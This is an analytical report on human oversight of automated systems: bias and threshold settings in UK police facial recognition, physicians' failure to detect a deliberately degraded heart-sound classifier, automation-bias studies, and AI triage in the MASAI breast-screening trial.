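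At a threshold of 0.8, the false-match rate for Black volunteers is about 137 times the rate for white volunteers, but that ratio is unreliable. The standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if only one white volunteer had been falsely matched, and one more or one fewer would change the ratio greatly. The direction of the difference is not in doubt, since chance alone would produce a gap like this less than once in a thousand tests. At a threshold of 0.7, the ratio falls to 4.4, but the gap grows from about 5 percentage points to 39. Someone who tracked only the ratio would wrongly conclude that the lower threshold was fairer.

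Raising the threshold makes the software miss more true matches, and the miss rate also differs by ethnic group. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software found the true match for 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of white and 86.9% of Black subjects.

A false match harms somebody in the database, who may become a suspect in a case they have nothing to do with, rather than the unknown person in the probe image. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe. The laboratory therefore estimated the demographic mix of false candidates ranked first, at a threshold of 0.7, if the probe images followed national arrest figures. White men make up about 69% of those arrests and would be 29% of the false first candidates. Asian men make up 7% of the arrests and would be 27% of the candidates, and Black women 1% and 9%. The laboratory also found that the mix of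 probe images could affect the balance of candidates more than the bias in the algorithm did.

### How police chiefs raised the threshold and lowered it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report from internal documents, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches returning possible matches fell from 56% to 14%, and the Council reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The documents describe a once effective tactic that now "returned results of limited benefit".

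A fall of that size could happen with few useful leads lost. Suppose 1,000 searches use pictures as good as the laboratory's, and 100 of the people wanted are in the database. At a threshold of 0.7, about 100 searches find the right person and 293 of the other 900 return only wrong people. At 0.85, about 97 find the right person and 2 return only wrong people. Searches with a possible match fall by three-quarters, from 393 to 99, much like the drop the police saw, but the police lose only two or three correct identifications.

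Real probe images are often blurred or badly lit, which lowers the scores of true matches too, so the police probably lost a larger share of correct leads than this. They could have measured the loss by rerunning solved cases, where they already knew the suspect, at both thresholds. A count of possible matches doesn't measure it, because the count also includes people who only look like the suspect.

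The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. According to the Home Office summary, the software's success rate at the operational setting is over 99% when the right person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software found the right person in only 97.4% of such searches at a threshold of 0.85, so the police setting is probably about 0.8 or lower. In that range the differences between groups are large.

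The data-protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the bias either. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO had heard of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

### The defence that people catch the errors

The Home Office maintains that its "manual safeguards" reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. A trained operator and an investigating officer both look at every potential match, and the software makes no decisions. After the test results, the police reissued their training and guidance to remind staff of these checks.

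There is some evidence that people discard most of the candidates the software returns. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches of two databases, or 2%. If Scottish searches return candidates anywhere near as often as the national figures suggest, staff there confirm very few of them. But rejecting many candidates does not show that staff reject the incorrect ones. The National Physical Laboratory measured a bias but did not evaluate the operators' checks, which the Home Office presented as a safeguard against it.

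Even very good checks would not remove the disparity. An example is 1,000 searches for each group, none with a true match in the database, at the rates for a threshold of 0.8.

| Searches with false candidates, per 1,000 | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 0.4 | 40 | 55 |
| Reviewers reject 90% in every group | 0.04 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Reviewers reject 90% for white people, 80% for others | 0.04 | 8 | 11 |

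Reviewers who reject nine in ten of these false results cut the harm tenfold for everyone, which is well worth having. The ratio between the groups stays the same, because every rate falls by the same factor. Just to bring the Black rate down to the white rate before review, reviewers would have to reject 99.3% of the false results for Black people. They would have to be far better at spotting errors for the group with the most errors, and a general reminder to check carefully would not make them so. If they are somewhat worse at it, as in the last row, the disparity doubles.

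Police searches may well return more false candidates than the laboratory test did, because the police database is about 100 times larger and each additional face is another chance of a close resemblance. The ethnic mix of the two databases also differs, so the rates for different groups would not all rise by the same factor.

### How well people compare faces

A 90% rejection rate is also a generous estimate of the reviewers' performance. Comparing photographs of strangers is harder than most people expect, and face-recognition software makes it harder still by picking out the strangers who look most alike. David White and colleagues tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), using software that screened Australian passport applications for fraud. Participants had to decide whether a target face was among the candidates that the software had chosen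 from a large database. They made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training and experience, were 20 percentage points more accurate.

For police forces, the comparison between passport officers and examiners matters most. Years of using the software did not make people good at checking its results, so a force can't assume that its operators have learned to do this on the job.

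In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin examined how a machine's verdict influences people comparing faces. Volunteers rated how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. Some first saw a label stating an identity decision, attributed to either a computer or another person. The labels shifted their ratings towards the stated decision, whichever source was named. In signal-detection terms, the volunteers' sensitivity stayed the same but their criterion moved, so a "same person" label made them accept a weaker resemblance.

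Benk and Miller's later experiment with word lists found the same kind of shift, which suggests that the effect is not limited to faces. Every face that police operators review comes with a version of that label, because the software has put it forward as a possible match. The investigating officer sees a stronger version, a colleague's confirmation of the match.

These experiments tested volunteers and passport staff, and a police operator with time and a clear image might do better. Other evidence, such as an alibi or a phone record, can also rule out even a perfect lookalike, but only if someone checks it.

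### What inspectors and auditors found

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the system, and it published its findings on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, quotes the finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". RFR, or retrospective facial recognition, is the search of pictures taken earlier rather than live scanning of a crowd. Some investigators did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a result and took inappropriate action.

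These findings count heavily against the official defence. Training had always included the rule that a match is only a lead, and the police had reissued the rule less than a year earlier, yet some of the people it was meant for did not know it. Inspectors also found operators uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. They found forces keeping custody photographs that they should have deleted, so the people in those photographs can still turn up as false candidates.

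In 2025 the inspectorate encouraged wider use of face recognition, urging forces to search the database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. If forces run more searches without better checks, officers will have more false candidates to act on.

Wilding and Boffey found that police documents from November 2025 recorded no reports of wrongful arrests after database searches. This is reassuring only if forces would notice and report such an arrest. CaraComp lists incomplete logging among the inspectors' findings, and without a log nobody can trace a mistaken arrest back to a search. A count of arrests also excludes people whom police questioned and let go.

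The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited five forces and published its conclusions in August 2026. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the ICO found better compliance with data-protection law for live face recognition than for retrospective searches. The ICO asked for senior oversight, staff training, clear records, and checks on accuracy and bias. The forces accepted all 107 of its recommendations at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (ICO, 2026) notes that one of the five, Essex, had paused its live cameras over possible accuracy and bias problems before the auditors arrived. So a force can stop using a system when it finds such a problem, although the police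 chiefs did not do so in 2024.

The best-documented wrongful arrests after face matches come from the United States. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a poor surveillance picture of the thief to Williams's old driving-licence photograph. Police had then put his photograph in a line-up and shown it to a security contractor, who had seen the thief only on video and picked Williams out. This appeared to corroborate the match but added almost no evidence, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and anyone comparing him with the video was likely to choose him too. The 2024 settlement of his lawsuit bars Detroit police from arresting anyone on a face match alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

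### New software and a planned law

The government plans to replace the algorithm and to legislate. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), an announcement of 4 November, describes the new retrospective algorithm as "without bias" and says forces can adopt it from 2027. A year earlier, the department said more carefully that the police could use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation".

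The same is nearly true of the old algorithm. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found differences in false positives that were not statistically significant, and at 0.9 it found no false positives at all. The police had such a setting and gave it up because it produced fewer leads. Unless something stops them, they could lower the threshold on the new software too.

"No significant variation" is also a weaker result than it sounds when few people take part. At 0.85, the rate was still 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for white women, but the difference was not statistically significant. By a common rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong for n people, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. The laboratory's volunteers included 60 Black women, so even if none of them had been falsely matched, the true rate could have been as high as one in 20.

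The planned law would require independent testing for bias and create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for the police, and a single oversight body to take over the work of existing ones. Most of the details will come later, in a Police Reform Bill and a code of practice. *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), from the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan but asks how meaningful oversight will work in practice and who will judge whether a technology works. If the tests covered only the software, as the laboratory's did, the human checks would again go unmeasured.

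### Requirements that a buyer could test

A ministry that buys such a system can write into the contract a limit on the false positive rate for the worst-affected group instead of the average. In the laboratory's results, a limit of 1% for each combination of ethnicity and sex would have ruled out a threshold of 0.8, where the rate for Black women was 9.9%, and narrowly ruled out 0.85. A 1% limit on the average would have allowed 0.85, where the overall rate was 0.2%. The test should use a database of realistic size and pictures like those officers submit. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes at least 300 people from each group, even if the software produces no false positives.

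Another option is a separate threshold for each group. The laboratory's figures imply that a threshold of 0.85 for Black people and one between 0.75 and 0.8 for white people would give both groups a false positive rate of about 0.6%. But the software or the operator would have to guess the ethnicity of an unknown person in a blurred picture, and a wrong guess would apply the wrong threshold. A single threshold strict enough for the worst-affected group avoids the need to guess. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 would have lost 1.6 true matches in every 100 overall, and 3.6 in every 100 for Black men. Whatever the threshold, the system should prevent a force from lowering it unless the force runs a new test by group and notifies the regulator.

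Software can enforce image quality more easily than a training course can. The system can refuse a picture that is too blurred or too small, and require the operator to mark one face when there are several. A tester can check this by submitting a few hundred unsuitable pictures and counting how many the system accepts. The test should also include usable pictures to check that the system doesn't refuse too many, since a poor picture is sometimes all the police have.

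Operators need testing too. Managers can mix test searches in with real ones, some with the right person on the list and some with only lookalikes. They can then record, separately for each group, how often operators reject the wrong faces and how often they dismiss the right one. If the display hides the scores and shuffles the candidates, operators have less reason to favour the software's top match. Managers can use the test searches to measure whether this improves operators' decisions.

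Every result should carry the label "lead, not evidence", including any copy that reaches an investigating officer. The label is easy to add, but the inspectors' findings suggest that it won't do much on its own. A force should also ask investigators, without warning, what a match permits them to do, and count the wrong answers.

The system should also require the officer to record corroborating evidence before requesting an arrest. The evidence has to be independent of the resemblance, such as a phone record or stolen goods, and a line-up built around the candidate's face should not qualify. An auditor can then sample arrests that followed a search and check whether the officer recorded the evidence before the arrest, and whether it would have pointed to the same person without the software's suggestion.

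## Physicians checking a heart-sound classifier that was made to fail

The bias in the police software existed from the start, and a laboratory could measure it. Other faults appear later. A classifier that worked well for months can begin to make mistakes after a clinic buys a different microphone or a software update goes wrong. Hospitals rely on physicians to notice such faults. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether they do, using a heart-sound classifier that got worse during the session.

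### How the experiment worked

The study calls its 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, who still work under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal, where abnormal mostly meant a heart murmur. They could replay a recording as often as they liked, and a screen showed the sound as a graph.

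The researchers told participants that an AI system would advise them and that it had scored 96% in validation, but the researchers had edited its answers by hand to produce a planned number of errors. The answers were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the graphs also came from different recordings than the sounds, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

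Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, recorded their own answer and their confidence in it, and then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs. Recording a judgement first is a kind of cognitive forcing, a design that makes the reviewer think before accepting an output. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help people catch the AI's errors.

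### Accuracy fell with the machine's

Participants' final accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last because the AI's advice got worse. The recordings had not become harder, since a pilot study had matched the blocks for difficulty, and the answers that the judgement-first group gave before seeing the AI's did not become significantly less accurate.

In the first block, participants would have scored 90% by always following the AI. By the accuracy formula, they lost more correct answers by wrongly overriding the AI than they gained by catching its errors. They wrongly overrode between 9.5% and 20.6% of its correct answers in that block. The lower figure assumes they missed all the AI's errors, and the higher one assumes they caught them all.

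Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so final accuracy equalled the share of AI errors that participants caught. The AI-first group caught 64.58% of the errors, and the judgement-first group caught 52.08%, about chance. Because there were only two classes, the AI contradicted every correct first judgement and agreed with every incorrect one. If the judgement-first participants had kept their first answers, their accuracy would not have dropped, but enough of them gave up correct answers that the group fell below its unaided accuracy.

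The divergence between the two groups over the four blocks was statistically significant. The 12.5-point gap in the last block is weaker evidence that judging first does harm, because scores varied so much that two groups of 24 would differ by that much about 9% of the time by chance. The gap is stronger evidence that judging first has no large benefit.

The AI was wrong on 19 of the last 30 recordings, but few participants realised that its performance had declined. After the session, 6 of them (12.5%) reported the decline unprompted. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said it had become less reliable.

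### Why physicians doubted themselves

Automation bias may explain part of this, but the judgement-first group had formed a view before seeing the AI's classification. In that group, confidence in the first judgements had dropped by the third block, although the judgements were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI was not clearly lower until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question themselves rather than the AI. Over the whole session, confidence in final answers and trust in the AI fell by almost the same amount, 0.35 and 0.37 points on five-point scales, so they differed in when they fell.

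Physicians who believed the 96% figure had good reason to defer to the AI. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, thinks the AI is right 96% of the time, and makes mistakes independently of it. When the two disagree, the physician should expect the AI to be right six times out of seven. Nothing in the procedure Schlicker and colleagues describe would have corrected that belief, because participants did not learn the right answers as they went along.

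Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment differed from hospital work in several ways. Participants had no patient to examine or vital signs to consult. The AI's accuracy fell quickly to zero, while a real fault may be slight or may come and go. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. The last block combined wrong answers with mismatched graphs, so it is unclear which mattered more. Experience made no difference to the results, but with only 11 experienced doctors, the study could easily have missed one. In a clinic, fatigue and time pressure would probably make the faults harder to spot.

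### Two standards of success

Schlicker and colleagues propose two definitions of successful oversight. Under the first, the person and the AI together must do better than the AI alone. Under the second, they must do at least as well as the person would without the AI. In the first block, participants did not do better than the AI alone. In the other three blocks they did, but they fell below the unaided level.

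The two standards protect against different things, because beating the AI gets easier as the AI gets worse, while matching the unaided physician gets easier as it improves. In the last block, a single correct answer was enough to beat the AI. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats unaided human performance as the minimum, but points out that people can reach it by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are. It is then unclear why a person should take part at all, unless there are legal or ethical reasons.

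A hospital therefore needs to compare physicians using the classifier with both the classifier alone and physicians working unaided. While the classifier works, the first comparison shows whether the reviewers add anything. When it breaks, the second shows whether patients would be better off with the system switched off. The second comparison requires measuring how well the staff do without the system, which the hospital should do before installing it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and mostly measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients.

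### Other tests of judging first

Cognitive forcing did better in an earlier online experiment. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or commit to an answer before seeing them.

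When the AI was wrong about a meal, people named the right ingredient in 8% of their answers if they saw its suggestion immediately. The three forcing designs raised this to 27%, still well below the 49% for people without any AI. The forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

Forcing made no difference to accuracy over all the meals, with 57% correct against 56%. These figures imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. Participants seem to have resisted the AI's advice more in general, so their losses when it was right cancelled out their gains when it was wrong. Forcing could still be worthwhile where missing an AI error does much more harm than wrongly overriding a correct suggestion.

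In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the AI erred by failing to recognise an ingredient that anyone could see by looking carefully at the picture. A faint murmur is much harder to check, which may be why a pause to think helped the physicians less. The experiment also found that people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. A deployer who chooses a display by asking staff which they prefer might therefore remove the one that protects patients.

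In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from photographs, and varied whether they saw the AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis. The order made no significant difference to the accuracy of final diagnoses, which both groups gave after considering the AI's answer. More people in the AI-first groups were fully deferential, meaning that they got no case right when the AI was wrong. Among physicians who also read explanations from a language model, this share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. But each participant saw only two or three wrong outputs, so one lucky answer could change a person's category. Xu and colleagues call their findings clear evidence for having people judge first, which is too strong because final accuracy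 didn't improve.

### Training and explanations

Training might help if physicians defer because they know too little about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, recruited 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

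Every participant had taken the course, so the trial did not measure how much worse untrained physicians would have done. But a large problem remained even after 20 hours of training. A warning on the login page, which might satisfy the AI Act, would presumably help less.

Explanations have a mixed record too. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), gave 457 hospital clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. Some saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia too readily in patients over 80. Clinicians got 73% of diagnoses right on their own, and the biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When heat maps showed which parts of the X-ray the model had used, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement. The heat maps could highlight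 areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, but clinicians mostly did not take this as a sign of bias.

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, a language model's explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. With explanations, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong, compared with 8.6 and 14.6 points when they saw only the prediction. Wrong advice hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise. But the physicians' task was much harder. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change.

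Specialists may benefit more from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with plain AI support and 82.7% when the system also explained its predictions. With the explanations, 34 of them improved and 20 got worse.

A warning about the particular case looks more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial tested the cues together,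 so the benchmark figure may have contributed nothing. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than errors a model makes by itself, which similar models may share.

### When reviewers see the outcomes

Physicians can, in principle, discover a bad classifier by watching what happens to their patients, and *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether they do. In the first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians learned each outcome immediately.

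The physicians gave the drug to 89.3% of the patients labelled "high" and 55.7% of those labelled "low". Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating for both was 50. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, but they still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "high" group and 47.2 for the "low" group.

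The first experiment shows how review can create a disparity between groups from a meaningless label. At those treatment rates, about 65% of "high" patients and 48% of "low" patients would recover, purely because physicians treated them differently. An auditor who compared recovery rates by label would conclude that the AI was right. The auditor would find the mistake only by comparing the two labels separately among treated and untreated patients.

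The physicians knew nothing about the invented disease except the label, so deferring to the label was partly reasonable, as Vinas and colleagues admit. The physicians also had to keep track of 60 outcomes in their heads, though a program could have put the four recovery rates in a small table.

Feedback may work better when it gives the correct answer to each case. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined 74 published studies of people working with AI and found that only ten included such feedback. When people received explanations without feedback, the human–AI pair tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, the pair appeared to do better, though the estimate was uncertain. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between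 them could explain the results.

### What the meta-analyses found

Those 74 studies come from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that Mishra and colleagues cited. It expresses differences in standard deviations to make results from different tasks comparable. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.23. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

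Relative skill mattered much more. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one of the experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with help from an AI that was 73% accurate. An equally accurate AI raised people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews from 55% to 69%, so they would have done better to follow it every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

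This fits the heart-sound results only in part. In the last three blocks, the physicians were better than the AI, yet they did worse with it than on their own. The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly used systems with a stable accuracy that people could get used to, whereas the physicians had a figure of 96% in mind when the AI's accuracy had already fallen below that.

Newer AI has not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. So was having people and AI handle different parts of a task, which also narrowed the shortfall. The agents may have misread some studies, since the researchers checked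 only 30 papers at each stage, and the analysis leaves out simple classifiers.

### Requirements for a system that may break

The system should have the reviewer record a judgement before it displays the output, and should keep that judgement. The record lets the hospital measure unaided accuracy and see when the AI changes reviewers' minds. This is a better reason for the requirement than a higher catch rate, which the evidence does not support counting on. If a first judgement on every case takes too long, a random tenth of cases would still provide the measurement. Xu and colleagues suggest asking for a second human opinion when the AI significantly alters someone's assessment. In the last heart-sound block, this rule would have called for a second opinion every time a physician was about to abandon a correct judgement.

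*Uncertainty cues.* The screen should show the classifier's accuracy from the latest local test, with the date, and not present an old validation score as current performance. Warnings about single cases should come from something other than the classifier, because a broken classifier's confidence scores may also be wrong. A simple program could have detected that a sound and its graph came from different recordings. A warning that appears on half of all cases will soon lose its effect, so before launch the provider should measure how often the warning appears on wrong and on correct outputs, separately for each patient group.

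Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect malfunctions, because they can track many cases at once. One method is to run 20 recordings with known diagnoses through the classifier every week and raise an alarm if it gets five or more wrong. Another, which needs no known diagnoses, is to track how often physicians' first judgements agree with the AI's answers. The table applies both methods to the accuracy levels in the experiment, assuming that physicians are right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent of the AI's.

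| AI accuracy | Chance that the weekly test raises an alarm | Agreement with first judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 74% |
| 60% | 95% | 56% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 0% | 100% | 20% |

The weekly test would very probably have caught the fault at the second block, but would also raise about two false alarms a year. It would miss a faulty microphone, because the test recordings never pass through it. Agreement rates would reveal such a fault because they come from live cases.

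Both checks need separate results for each patient group. If the classifier's accuracy drops to 60% for a tenth of patients and stays at 90% for the rest, the overall figure falls only to 87%. A mixed set of 20 recordings would then rarely raise the alarm, while 20 recordings from the affected group would raise it 95% of the time.

The provider should also decide in advance what happens when an alarm goes off. The safest response is to hide the AI's answers until someone has found the fault, because from the second block onwards the physicians would have done better without them.

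## Breast screening: deciding which images get which readers

In the heart-sound experiment, one physician checked every answer the AI gave. A designer can instead use the classifier's score to decide how much human attention each case gets. Breast-screening programmes have good reason to try this, because many already pay two experts to read every image, and almost all the images are normal.

### Two radiologists for every woman

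European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to clear the woman or recall her for further tests. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes a programme in which the two readers work independently and a highly experienced colleague settles any disagreement. In southern Sweden, the second reader can see the first one's assessment, and two radiologists discuss difficult cases at a consensus meeting. As with the AI Act's two-person check, a second reader who sees the first assessment may copy it.

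In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. A second reader therefore looks at nearly 2,300 mammograms to find one more cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Even with two readers, some cancers are missed. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, called interval cancers, generally have a worse prognosis. In retrospective studies, 20% to 30% of them had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

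### How the MASAI trial used a risk score

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested a different way to assign readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system. The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

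Readers could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, but readers looked at the image first without the marks and then with them. The software flagged the riskiest 1% of mammograms, and readers had instructions to recall the woman unless the flag was obviously wrong. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. A person read every mammogram, and radiologists always made the final decision.

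The trial included a safety check after about 80,000 women. The researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, but the rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 under double reading. Radiologists had done 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group (46,345, compared with 83,231). The interim figures by score show how radiologists could find at least as many cancers with so many fewer readings.

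| Risk score | Mammograms | Readers | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The second reader looked at only 7% of the mammograms, but these contained 85% of the cancers that screening found.

### More cancers found, with a caveat

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. Readers correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer in both groups (the specificity), so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms.

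Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. This difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper figure is just within the trial's preset limit of 20% more interval cancers under the new arrangement.

The rise in sensitivity looks larger than the fall in interval cancers because the trial calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group, 76 more than the 262 in the other group. The interval-cancer rates imply about 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of only 11. Because the trial assigned participants at random, the two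 groups probably had similar numbers of cancers to begin with. Most of the 76 extra cancers would therefore have been found in a later screening round, or never.

Finding a dangerous cancer one screening round earlier helps the patient, but finding one that would never have caused harm leads to needless treatment. The extra invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. About half of the additional in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, were high-grade, and the number of the lowest grade did not increase. These results are fairly reassuring, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

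### What the trial cannot separate

In MASAI, the AI group differed from the standard group in the number of readers, the visible risk scores, the marks and the instruction about the riskiest 1%. Any of these differences could have produced the extra detections, and one might have done harm that the others outweighed. A trial would need more groups to separate their effects, such as one in which the software chose the number of readers but showed them no scores or marks.

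Lång and colleagues deliberately tried to use the machine's influence on readers. They expected a low score to make readers recall fewer healthy women, and a high score to make them miss fewer cancers. Signal detection theory supports letting the score influence readers, because a reader's best criterion for recall depends on how common cancer is, and the score is useful information about that. Judging by the cancers readers found, there were about 13 healthy women for every woman with cancer at a score of 10, and about 5,000 at scores of 1 to 7.

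Readers may become careless with low-risk images, and the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets as targets get rarer. Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores and marks had not caused harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate was unchanged. But that rate doesn't count cancers that readers missed because the software gave them a low score. The later count of interval cancers is better evidence, though fewer misses at high scores could offset more misses at low scores in the total.

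The interim figures suggest that readers used their own judgement. They recalled only 189 of the 490 women whose mammograms the software had flagged as extra high risk, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Of the women recalled, 136 had cancer.

All the reading took place at one Swedish hospital, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Gommers and colleagues found the gain in sensitivity across ages and levels of breast density. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so MASAI cannot show whether the software scored cancers lower in some ethnic groups, leaving those images with one reader instead of two.

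### When the suggestion is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an experiment that the European Data Protection Supervisor cites, seems to support the opposite conclusion. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from what the researchers presented as an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

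| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between readers' accuracy with right suggestions and with wrong ones includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates how much worse a wrong suggestion is than no suggestion.

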